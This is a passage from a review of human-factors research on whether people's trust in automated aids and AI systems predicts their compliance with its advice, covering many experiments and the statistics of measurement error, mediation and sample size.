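Average trust can change within minutes. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, pedestrians' trust in the signals that automated vehicles display to them averaged 4.75 before use, rose to 5.32 after the signals had worked, and fell to 4.04 after some had malfunctioned. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, people's trust in a reliable robot rose significantly between the first and second of five steps, but not between any later ones.

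These averages don't show whether the people who trusted most at the start still trusted most at the end. If everyone's trust had risen by exactly half a point, early and late trust would correlate perfectly.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) compared individuals in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Seventy-five people first answered six questions about their propensity to trust machines. They then looked at 150 pictures and took a memory test, picking the picture they had seen before from each of 40 pairs. For each pair they made a choice, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again, and learned whether their final choice was correct. Because each pair had only two pictures, this also told them whether the aid had been right. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

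Trust after the last trial averaged 56.6 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 73.8 in the 80% group and 81.6 in the 90% group. Among people with equally reliable aids, those who scored 10 points higher on propensity also trusted the aid about 4.5 points more at the end. People whose aid was 10 percentage points more reliable trusted it about 13 points more. The published results imply partial correlations with final trust of about 0.31 for propensity and 0.50 for reliability.

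So 40 rounds of feedback had not erased the initial differences. If people's starting trust in the aid had equalled their propensity scores, keeping 45% of the gap would mean they gave that starting trust as much weight as about 33 past cases, rather than ten. Some of the link may also come from people who pick high numbers on any scale.

Propensity had no significant effect on how much trust rose or fell after each trial, but the gap could still have narrowed. A gap that shrinks from 10 points to 4.5 over 39 changes closes by an average of only 0.14 points per trial, which is probably too little for a study of this size to detect.

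Yang and colleagues did not report whether propensity or trust predicted how often people switched to the aid's answer. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured switching in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. They analysed results from 80 online workers who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, then saw an aid's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the workers and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Workers received no feedback on which answers were correct.

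Trust stayed level in both groups, but their behaviour diverged. When the aid disagreed with them, people with the improving aid switched to its answer about 2 percentage points more often with each block of 50 trials, while people with the worsening aid switched about 3 points less often. The difference between these trends was significant, though neither trend was significant alone.

Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. Another possible explanation is that switching could follow the aid's reliability even if nobody noticed that the reliability had changed. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they are probably less sure of those answers, whereas an aid that is right half the time often contradicts good answers.

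The workers also rated their trust in the aid once before using it. The published results cover only group averages, so they don't show whether this rating predicted compliance. A reanalysis could check whether the workers who gave the highest first ratings later switched most.

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had earlier used a similar task in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Trust fell in both groups, even though the reliability of one group's aid improved from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, trust rose in a group whose aid started at 70%, so a very poor start may be hard to overcome.

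In a follow-up study, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Those who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout than the other group did, and neither group's trust followed the later changes in reliability. By the arithmetic used for Frank and Grace, the two groups' trust should have converged, because by the end both had seen the aid get about 225 of 300 trials right.

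The effects of first experiences may therefore last longer than simple counting implies. But the statistical test appears to treat repeated ratings from the same person as coming from different people, which overstates how certain the result is. People also gave their first rating after ten trials, so the result concerns early experience, not trust before use.

### Comparing trust measured before, during and after use

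Pharmer and colleagues found high correlations, up to 0.67, between trust and compliance in their ship experiments, but they used trust ratings that students gave only after the last encounter.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants checked eight factual claims with help from an AI, each time deciding whether to use its verdict or do more research. This study also asked about trust afterwards. People who trusted the AI more used its verdict more often (r = 0.43). Yet within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, the reported correlations are negative, from -0.17 to -0.35. Negative correlations within the groups could produce a positive one overall only if the groups differed greatly in both average trust and average use of the AI, and the study found no significant differences in either. At least one of the reported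 results is probably wrong, so the 0.43 deserves little weight.

| When people rated trust | Study | Correlation with following or using the system |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Gurney and colleagues | 0.07, 0.05 and -0.24 |
| Before | Rossi and colleagues, storyboard | About 0.20 for one of four parts |
| Before | Ranes and colleagues | No link found |
| During | Ranes and colleagues | No link found |
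| During | *Adjust for Trust* | 0.80 to 0.95, across trust levels |
| After | Pharmer and colleagues | 0.45, 0.59 and 0.67 |
| After | Chavaillaz and colleagues | 0.56 for students, -0.06 for screeners |
| After | Warren and colleagues | 0.43 overall, negative within groups |

Trust ratings given after use are mostly more strongly linked to compliance than ratings given before use, but the studies differ in more than timing. For example, Gurney and colleagues asked about trust in other people, while Pharmer and colleagues asked about the aid itself. Ranes and colleagues questioned the same aviators before and during use and found no link at either time, but they had only 17 participants.

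The correlations from *Adjust for Trust* look far stronger than the rest, but they are based only on trust ratings made after people had started using the system. Eighty people, 20 of them doctors, each worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. On each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem, if the person's first answer to that problem differed from the AI's. They left out everyone's first problem because no trust rating existed yet.

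They also pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by trust rating, and calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer at each level. Averaging removes most of the variation between single decisions. Suppose the switching rate rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, with the same number of decisions at each level. The correlation is then 1 across the eleven levels but about 0.25 across the individual decisions.

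A recent trust rating can still be useful. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, giving people an explanation that supported the AI's advice reduced their rejections of correct advice by 13% to 31%. Timing such explanations requires a measure of current trust, which a questionnaire given before the first problem can't provide.

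### Why late ratings can reflect earlier choices

After people have used a system, their trust depends partly on what they did with its advice, so two people who see the same errors can end up with different levels of trust. In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, when people chose the right picture and then received a wrong recommendation, their trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if they changed their answer and 3.7 points if they kept it. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a mistake and by 1.2 points when people had already been right.

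Using the system doesn't always strengthen the correlation between trust and compliance. Someone who follows every recommendation also follows the bad ones, and so loses more trust each time the system is wrong.

Good results may explain part of the link between trust and compliance. In the first ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, students with better scores complied more and tended to trust the aid more (r = 0.36, not significant). Holding the score constant lowers the correlation between trust and compliance from 0.45 to about 0.31, though this adjustment could also remove some of trust's real effect. The sample may have been small, because the reported significance levels would fit 20 to 30 people better than the full 72.

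A single late rating also can't show how much people trusted the system earlier. In the second experiment, students complied with 81% of the advice on easy problems and 64% on the hardest. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of trust, because the aid made more mistakes on hard problems. This explanation is plausible, but the students never rated their trust separately for easy and hard problems.

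Even final ratings may miss some of what people's behaviour has adjusted to. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, 2022), people played an oil-drilling game with computer advice. The advice's accuracy had a larger effect on what players did than on how willing they later said they were to accept the system. Patton and Wickens pooled studies and found the reverse. The effect of reliability on trust was more than twice its effect on dependence. Whether ratings or behaviour respond more seems to vary with the task.

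### How two moderate links make a weak one

Frank's and Grace's estimates moved closer together, but Grace's stayed higher. If everyone adjusted in the same way, initial trust would still correlate perfectly with later trust. The correlation falls because, once the initial differences in trust have shrunk, other differences between people explain more of the variation in later trust.

Suppose that people's initial estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that 40 cases reduce this to 2. Unrelated differences, such as how heavily each person counts failures, add a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between initial and later trust is then:

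2 ÷ √(2² + 5²) ≈ 0.37

Now round this to 0.4, and suppose that later trust also correlates at 0.4 with compliance. If there is no other path from initial trust to compliance, the two links multiply, as in the earlier chain from propensity to compliance:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

Each link accounts for 16% of the variance, but initial trust and compliance share less than 3% of theirs. A study needs about 50 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, and about 300 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.16. Experiments with 17 aviators or 53 cadets could easily miss a correlation of 0.16.

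The result is close to Patton's pooled average of 0.15, but that average mixes trust ratings taken at different times, so the match doesn't confirm the calculation.

In real studies, the two links can differ in strength. Yang and colleagues' 0.31 is a fair estimate of the link from propensity to later trust in their task. Among Ranes and colleagues' aviators, the first link was stronger (about 0.49), but there was no sign of the second.

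The multiplication also fails if initial trust affects compliance by another path. If first impressions start a habit that continues after trust has changed, the overall correlation will be higher than 0.16. Other paths can lower the correlation or make it negative. That may have happened in Gurney and colleagues' third dataset, where the correlation was negative. Two positive links can't produce a negative correlation by themselves, so either one of the links was negative or something besides trust in the robot made people with higher trust scores less likely to comply.

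## What besides trust decides whether people comply?

Two screeners can trust an aid equally and still respond differently to its alarms. One may be more confident in her own judgment, more hurried or more afraid of missing a weapon. Such differences weaken the correlation between trust and compliance if they are unrelated to trust. Some also change from one alarm to the next, so a questionnaire given beforehand can't measure them.

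### Self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. If so, the best predictor of use is the gap between the two:

gap = trust − self-confidence

Patton tested this idea in three experiments. All three recorded whether people switched an aid on, which is dependence but not compliance. People rated their trust only after making that choice.

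In the first experiment, about 150 students ran a simulated warehouse. They had three seconds to send off each truck once it was full, while also matching package codes on the other half of the screen. An alert told them when a truck was full, and it was right in 13 of 15 cases. After trying the task with and without the alert, students chose twice whether to have it on.

Self-confidence fell steadily from students who never chose the alert, to those who chose it once, to those who chose it twice. Students who never chose it also trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it twice trusted it no more than those who chose it once. Trust may therefore work partly as a threshold, where people who distrust an aid leave it off but more trust beyond a certain level makes little difference. An ordinary correlation would understate a link of this kind.

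Students who first did the task by hand later chose the alert more often than those who started with the alert. The gap between trust and self-confidence was about the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the alert's benefit easier to see.

The other two experiments used a game in which people steer a ship and watch how other ships respond. One of the others is hunting or shadowing theirs, and an aid highlights likely suspects. People could choose in each round whether to use the aid. The table shows how their ratings correlated with how often they did:

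| | Second experiment | Third experiment, all rounds | Third experiment, rounds with 15 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Self-confidence | not reported | -0.28 | -0.18 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The second experiment had only 50 people, and neither of its correlations was statistically significant. In the third, with 86 people, the gap between trust and self-confidence predicted use better than trust did, but it shared only about 10% of its variance with use. Self-confidence alone did almost as well across all rounds (8%), though not in the rounds with 15 ships (3%). Subtracting one rating from the other may help because it cancels out some people's habit of picking high numbers on every scale.

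People's beliefs about their own skill seem to matter more than the skill itself. In the second experiment, accuracy without the aid was almost uncorrelated with use of the aid (r = 0.007), so the people who most needed help were no more likely to switch it on.

Other researchers have found no role for self-confidence. Drzakowski (2005) gave 253 students an optional automatic screener for X-ray images of luggage. Trust in the screener predicted its use, but self-confidence did not, either alone or in combination with trust. Patton also describes a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. Self-confidence may matter more for switching an aid on than for following one that is already running. This could explain Wiczorek and Meyer's result, because their automation was always on, but not Drzakowski's, because her screener was optional.

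Self-confidence alone also can't explain why the link between trust and use is so weak. If use depended entirely on the gap between trust and self-confidence, and self-confidence varied as much as trust but independently of it, trust would still correlate with use at 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71. The pooled average correlation is about 0.15.

### Certainty about a single answer

A screener who is generally confident can still be unsure about one bag. Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, measured certainty about a single decision in 494 Americans with no professional medical training. Participants first answered six questions about their propensity to trust technology. They then read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes, decided whether he needed professional care, and rated their certainty from 0 to 100. A mock app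 then contradicted whatever answer they had given, and they decided again.

Everyone disagreed with the app at first, so the share who switched, 78%, is a strict measure of compliance. Each additional 10 points of certainty lowered the odds of switching (the number who switch for each person who doesn't) by about 29%. At that rate, if 80% of people who are 70% certain switch, 59% of completely certain people would. In the trial, 19 of the 34 completely certain people (56%) switched.

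People who had been more certain followed the app less, but afterwards they rated their trust in it about as high as everyone else did. Certainty explained only 0.1% of the variance in trust.

The trial is also one of the larger tests of trust measured before use. People with a higher propensity to trust technology later reported more trust in the app, but they were not significantly more likely to follow its advice. A study of this size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13, so it would probably have detected a moderate link. However, each person made only one decision, and neither answer would have put the patient in danger. Propensity scores were bunched near the top of the scale, averaging 4.1 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Kopka and colleagues suggest the propensity questions may have referred to technology too broadly.

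Compliance can also depend on how much people think they know about AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. They decided again after talking to a chatbot that argued against the experts, and most of those who had approved the budget now rejected it. People who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to side with it, though they rated their trust only after deciding. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were also more likely to side with it, even though they trusted its competence less.

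### Explanations

Designers can try to raise trust by having a system explain its advice. Patton, Wickens and colleagues tested this in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) with 126 people who played a version of the ship game. The aid highlighted the most suspicious of six ships and was right 87% of the time. Half of the players also saw the aid's reason, for example that a ship had been shadowing theirs for 13 of the last 15 moves.

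Players who saw explanations trusted the aid more than those who did not, rating it 5.49 out of 7 on average compared with 5.03. But they agreed with it in 88% of rounds, compared with 86% for the others, and when the aid was wrong, 74% of their answers agreed with it, compared with 68%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Players seem to have read the explanations, because they took longer over their next move when the first one appeared (2.3 seconds, up from 1.7).

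This is weaker evidence against a link between trust and compliance than it may seem. The explanations raised trust by 0.37 standard deviations and compliance by 0.18, or 2 percentage points. If trust had a strong effect, with each standard deviation of trust raising compliance by half a standard deviation, compliance would have risen by 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.19 standard deviations. That is almost exactly the rise Patton and colleagues observed, so their experiment can't distinguish a strong effect from none.

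Wang and colleagues' West Point cadets provide a clearer case, since they trusted robots more but complied less when the robots stated their confidence.

### Workload

A busy person may follow an aid because checking it takes time. Patton cites four studies in which people depended more on automation as tasks became harder, and two that found the opposite. In a 2018 study by Karpinsky and colleagues, people under a heavier workload checked the automation less even though they trusted it less.

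Patton's third experiment shows that a harder task can make people use an aid much more, even when their trust stays the same. When the number of other ships rose from 2 to 15, use of the aid rose from 45% of rounds to 78%. Among people who rated their trust with both 2 and 15 ships, average trust hardly changed (3.20 and 3.21), while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. Lower self-confidence may explain part of the increase in use, but the number of ships still predicted use after Patton controlled for self-confidence.

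In the warehouse experiment, harder package codes had no significant effect on whether students used the truck alert. The alert didn't help with the codes, and the students felt about as confident as before, even though they made more mistakes. In Ranes and colleagues' study, by contrast, aviators complied more when they reported a higher workload.

### Risk

When more is at stake, people may want to keep control themselves. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people take simulated motorway drives in a self-driving car that let them watch videos. The first drive was in sunshine. The second was in heavy rain, and the car sometimes swerved slightly towards the lane marking. The researchers also told drivers that half their pay depended on how well the second drive went, though everyone received the full amount.

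| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the videos | 42% | 27% |

Trust and dependence fell together, as Lee and See's model predicts. Risk may therefore affect behaviour partly by lowering trust. But the swerves also gave drivers a reason to think the car was driving badly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of risk. Everyone took the low-risk drive first, though Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would have worked against their result, because trust usually rises as people get used to a system.

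These averages don't show whether the drivers who trusted the car most also took over least.

### Urgency and obedience

Danger can also lead people to comply if the system seems to offer the only way out. After their experiment in a smoke-filled building, Robinette and colleagues asked participants whether following the robot showed that they trusted it. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out that this question may have suggested the answer. They instead asked people why they would comply.

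In one of their studies, 50 people imagined a robot they had never seen before making three requests. It told them to follow it during a fire alarm, asked for their identity card, or asked them to unplug the internet cable of another robot that had broken down. Some then said they would comply if they knew that a specialist, such as a fire marshal or a security guard, had sent the robot:

| Request | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had sent the robot |
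|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot in a fire | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over an identity card | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug a cable | 32% | 44% |

Many people's reasons for following the robot in a fire had little to do with the robot's qualities. One person had no idea where else to go, "so my only option is to follow". Others were more willing to obey the robot because someone in authority backed it.

A questionnaire about general trust gives each person one score for all three requests, so that score can't explain why compliance among the same 50 people fell from 94% to 26%.

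Still, these were imagined situations, and Weerawardhana and colleagues did not measure trust. Some people might have trusted the robot more in a fire than when it asked for their identity card. How the researchers presented a request also mattered. When another group watched videos of the robots, between 66% and 88% said they would unplug the cable, depending on which robot asked.

### When reliability raises both trust and compliance

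Automation reliability is a different kind of cause, because it can make trust and compliance look closely related even when trusting people comply no more than others. Suppose that Anna, Ben, Frank and Grace each work with two aids, one that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time:

| | Trust in the 60% aid | Compliance with the 60% aid | Trust in the 90% aid | Compliance with the 90% aid |
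|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 50% | 5 | 80% |
| Ben | 2 | 60% | 5 | 90% |
| Frank | 4 | 50% | 7 | 80% |
| Grace | 4 | 60% | 7 | 90% |
| Average | 3 | 55% | 6 | 85% |

All four people trust the better aid more and follow it more. But within either aid, trust doesn't help predict who complies. Frank and Grace trust each aid 2 points more than Anna and Ben do, yet both pairs have the same average compliance. The correlation between trust and compliance is 0 for each aid, but 0.79 if a researcher combines all eight trust scores with their matching compliance scores.

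Trust scores would therefore help an employer choose between these aids but not between these screeners. Gurney and colleagues guarded against this confusion by controlling for which version of the robot each person worked with.

In the studies Patton reviewed, trust and dependence consistently rose together as automation became more reliable. The same happened in a 2021 study by Bowden and colleagues, who changed only how reliable people thought the automation was. Reliability has less consistent effects on whether people switch automation on. De Vries and colleagues found in 2003 that people used a route-planning aid more when it was more reliable, but Chavaillaz and colleagues found in 2016 that reliability didn't affect how much automation people chose.

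### How much of reliability's effect does trust carry?

A more reliable aid might increase compliance because people trust it more, or because they have simply learned that its alarms are usually right. Mediation analysis tries to separate these routes:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of reliability on trust × effect of trust on compliance at the same reliability)

Suppose a more reliable aid raises trust by 3 points and compliance by 30 percentage points. If each additional point of trust raises compliance by 4 percentage points when reliability is held constant, trust accounts for 3 × 4 = 12 of the 30 points, and the other 18 don't depend on trust. In the table of four screeners, trust has no effect on compliance when reliability is the same, so it accounts for none of the 30 points.

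In Chancey's *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response* (2013), 44 people did a simulated flying task while responding to a signalling system that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. They rated their trust halfway through the session so that, according to a 2015 article of the same name, it would be measured before the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Trust accounted for part of reliability's effect on how often people agreed with the system, but not for its effect on how quickly they reacted.

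*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar experiment with 88 people that separated false alarms from misses. False alarms affected compliance, and trust helped explain why. Misses affected reliance, but the evidence favoured no role for trust in that effect. Patton's correlations show the reverse pattern, with trust more closely related to reliance than to compliance. The two studies addressed different questions, since Patton compared people and this experiment tested how a system's errors change behaviour.

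The experiment also had a high-risk group and a low-risk group. People rated how well the system performed, how it worked and what it was for. When the analysis treated these parts of trust separately, false alarms had an effect through them only in the high-risk group. Chancey and colleagues argue that trust can play this role only when people face a clear choice and have something to lose. According to Chancey's 2016 dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, false alarms first affected people's judgement of the system's performance, which then influenced the other parts of their trust.

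These studies support the central claim of Lee and See's model, that people's experience of a system changes their trust and that trust then changes what they do. They also show that trust can affect compliance even when the correlation between the two across people is low.

This support is limited because the experimenters randomly assigned reliability but not trust. People who noticed more false alarms might have trusted the system less and complied less without the lower trust causing the lower compliance. Chancey also notes that several earlier studies that measured trust before behaviour did not find that trust mediated the effect, and suggests that other factors may predict people's responses better.

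Even if trust explains part of the effect, people form that trust by watching the system, so a questionnaire given before the first alarm can't measure it.

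## Could poor measurement explain the weak link?

Another possible defence of Lee and See's model is that trust before use influences compliance quite strongly, and the correlations look weak only because researchers ask the wrong questions, record too few decisions or test too few people. Social psychologists once had the same argument about attitudes in general. By the late 1960s they had at least 45 studies comparing attitudes with behaviour. In a 1969 review, Wicker wrote that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* that Wicker essentially called for abandoning the idea of attitudes.

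### Matching the question to the behaviour

Psychologists had long suspected that people gave answers that made them look good, so some disguised the purpose of their questions and others recorded sweating palms or pupil size instead. In the few studies that compared these methods with direct questions, the direct questions predicted behaviour better.

It helped more to ask about the right thing. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described any behaviour by its action, target, context and time. They found strong links only when the attitude and the behaviour shared at least the same target and action. When Anna complies, the action is sending a bag for a search, the target is a bag that this aid has flagged, the context is her checkpoint and the time is today's shift. Trust questionnaires differ in how much of this they cover:

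| Subject of the questionnaire | Example | Match with Anna's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | Do people usually keep their word? | None |
| Machines in general | Does she tend to trust machines? | Target, but only loosely |
| This aid | Is the aid reliable? | Target |
| Following this aid | Is it wise to search every bag it flags today? | Target, action and time |

There is strong evidence for matching the attitude measure to the behaviour it is meant to predict. Kraus (1995) pooled eight studies that varied this match and kept everything else the same. Attitudes towards the specific behaviour correlated with it at 0.54 (29% of variance shared), while general attitudes correlated with it at only 0.13 (2%).

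Some of the studies in Patton's pooled average of 0.15, including the one by Pharmer and colleagues, used questions about the particular system. Overly general questions therefore don't explain that average well, even though it is close to the 0.13. A mismatch between the questions and the system is a better explanation for the Disposition to Trust inventory's failure to predict compliance with a robot, because the inventory is about people.

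*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* compared three of these levels. In each of its first two experiments, 270 Americans rated their trust in people and in machines, then read about an AI system such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. They rated their trust in that system and said whether they would follow its recommendations. Trust in the system was linked more consistently to trust in machines than to trust in people, which mostly had no significant link with it. An equation that included all three kinds of trust explained more than 70% of the variance in intentions to follow the recommendations, and trust in the particular system contributed most.

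None of these people had used the system, so this is a very strong link for pre-interaction trust. But it links trust to intentions, which people reported on a similar seven-point scale right after rating their trust. People who tend to pick high numbers would have done so both times. The researchers recommend repeating the test with actual behaviour.

In a 2019 study by Jessup and colleagues, 55 people filled in three questionnaires and played a betting game with a small humanoid robot. One questionnaire was about trust in technology, another was identical except that "automated agent" replaced "technology", and the third was about complacency. The reworded version had better measurement consistency and was the only one that significantly predicted both how trustworthy people found the robot and how they bet.

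A small change in a questionnaire's wording may improve prediction. But with 55 people, a correlation of 0.27 is significant and one of 0.26 is not, so the reworded questionnaire may have predicted behaviour only slightly better than the original. Betting on a robot is also more like delegating a task than following an alarm.

*Automation Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) found a similar advantage for narrow questions. Answers to questions about monitoring automation correlated at -0.42 with how complacent people said they would be in hypothetical situations. Answers to questions about using automation to lighten one's workload did not correlate significantly with this measure.

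General attitudes can still predict behaviour if the measure of behaviour is just as general. In a 1974 study that Ajzen and colleagues describe, people's attitudes to religion poorly predicted most single religious acts but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a total across 100 different acts. Similarly, someone who trusts machines in general may follow more advice from navigation systems, spelling checkers and baggage scanners combined, without being especially compliant with any one of them. Responding to forty alarms from one aid repeats the same action, so it doesn't provide such a broad measure. Testing the idea would require measuring the same people's compliance across many kinds of system.

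Matching the question closely to compliance also has limits, because a question such as "Will you search the bags that the aid flags?" measures intention rather than trust. Anna may say yes because her supervisor told her to search them, and her answer could predict her compliance well even if she distrusts the aid.

Better wording also can't make up for a lack of experience. In a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio, people said how interesting they found several types of puzzle, then chose which ones to work on. Interest correlated with two measures of their choices at 0.51 and 0.54 among people who had already tried the puzzles, but at only 0.22 and 0.20 among those who had just read descriptions and seen solved examples. People who report their trust in automation before using it are like the second group. Even if a questionnaire measures their attitudes perfectly, their answers may predict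 behaviour poorly because those attitudes are not yet firm.

### How good are the trust questionnaires?

The most widely used questionnaire about trust in automation is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It includes statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue at George Mason University, rates such questionnaires on how well researchers followed guidelines for developing and checking them. It gives the Jian scale 46%, partly because Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned a list of words about trust into statements. Its entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives 62% to a newer questionnaire by Körber. These scores don't show how well either questionnaire predicts behaviour.

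*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the Jian scale on 1,485 Americans. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In one video the AI performed well, and in the other it failed, for example by claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but this model fitted the new data badly. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though imperfectly. The two scores correlated at -0.70, so people who trusted the AI more usually distrusted it less.

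Many researchers still combine trust and distrust answers into one score, which could hide part of a link with compliance. The loss is probably small. If distrust is related to compliance only because it overlaps with trust, and both halves count equally in the score, combining them would reduce a correlation of 0.16 to 0.15. The loss would be serious only if the distrust answers had no link with compliance at all, in which case a correlation of 0.28 would fall to 0.15.

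A questionnaire can also be biased without predicting any less well. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the Jian scale tilts ratings towards the positive end. If that adds half a point to everyone's score, the correlation with compliance stays the same, because the differences between people's scores don't change. The bias matters only if it pushes many people's scores to the top of the scale.

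Researchers often alter questionnaires as well. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that changing a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make such changes, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and that researchers rarely check the altered version. These changes make studies harder to compare. But the experiment by Jessup and colleagues suggests that an alteration can also improve prediction, so altered wording alone doesn't explain a weak correlation.

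### Correcting for measurement error

Measurement consistency is how closely people's answers to different questions in a questionnaire agree, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, recommend at least 0.8 for an established questionnaire and warn that values above 0.95 suggest the questions repeat each other. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, the Jian scale reached 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust.

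Inconsistent measures make correlations look weaker than they are, because random error in either measure blurs the pattern. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(consistency of trust × consistency of compliance)

With consistencies of 0.8 for trust and 0.6 for compliance, Patton's average becomes:

0.15 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.22

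Correcting for measurement error raises the shared variance from about 2% to about 5%, which is still small. The corrected correlation would reach 0.5 only if the consistency of both measures were as low as about 0.3, far below what researchers report for the main trust questionnaires.

The consistency of a compliance score depends heavily on how many decisions it covers. A screener with a steady 75% chance of following each alarm will follow 30 out of 40 on average, but sometimes 27 or 33 by luck. Suppose screeners who each see 40 alarms follow 75% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between screeners. Removing the part of that spread due to luck gives the first row below. The other rows show what would happen if the same screeners saw fewer alarms. All rows assume a consistency of 0.8 for trust.

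| Alarms per person | Consistency of compliance | Corrected correlation if the observed one is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

Measurement error is therefore a poor explanation for a weak link in studies with dozens of decisions per person, such as the ship experiments with 40 encounters, but a much better one in studies with only one decision. In the medical-app trial by Kopka and colleagues, 494 people each decided once whether to change their answer. With screeners like these, a correlation of 0.30 between perfect measures would shrink to about 0.08 in such a study. Even 494 people would probably be too few to detect that, so the trial's null result is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests.

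However, the robot experiments that Gurney and colleagues reanalysed are evidence against blaming the weak link on random measurement error. A person's first choice is a single yes-or-no decision, so it should contain far more random error than the average of 12 questionnaire answers. Random error therefore can't explain why the first choice predicted later compliance better than the questionnaire in all three datasets.

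The correction also can't help if a questionnaire consistently measures the wrong thing. In 1937 Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating, then let them mark their own tests and recorded who cheated. Armitage and Christian point out that his attitude scale was established and consistent, but the correlation between attitudes and cheating was only 0.02.

The correction also doesn't make a questionnaire more useful to an employer. The corrected correlation of 0.22 applies to trust and compliance measured without error, but an employer has only the actual questionnaire scores, which correlate with compliance at 0.15.

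### When nearly everyone complies

Trust can't predict differences in compliance if there are none, as in Robinette and colleagues' smoke-filled building, where everyone followed the robot.

The problem begins well before compliance reaches 100%. Suppose Anna's employer buys an aid so good that screeners follow an average of 39 out of 40 alarms (97.5%), and their underlying tendencies to comply have a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point. With 40 alarms each, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so most of the differences between scores would be random. The consistency of the scores would be about 0.14, compared with 0.81 in the earlier example, where average compliance was 75%. If the trust measure has a consistency of 0.8, a correlation of 0.30 between perfect measures would appear as 0.10 with this aid and 0.24 in the earlier example.

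Compliance varied little among the West Point cadets, which may have weakened its link with trust. This can't explain the results from the other two robot datasets or the aviators' decisions to delegate, where behaviour varied much more.

Trust scores can also vary too little to predict much, which may have happened in the medical-app trial. For example, if an employer recruits only people who already like technology, their trust scores may all be similar.

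Researchers can make compliance vary more by using harder cases or by counting only the alarms that contradict a person's first judgement. Combining results from good and bad aids does not solve the problem, because it can create a misleading correlation. In a workplace where everyone follows every alarm, the low variation is real, so a more precise measure would not make trust any more useful for predicting compliance.

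### How many people does a study need?

Razin and Feigh define statistical power as the probability that a test will detect an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed to detect a correlation is approximately:

people needed ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ arctanh(r))² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The arctanh function rescales the correlation so that its random error follows a bell curve. The formula gives about 347 people for a correlation of 0.15, about 85 for 0.3, and 29 for 0.5.

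| People in the study | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.48 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 18% |
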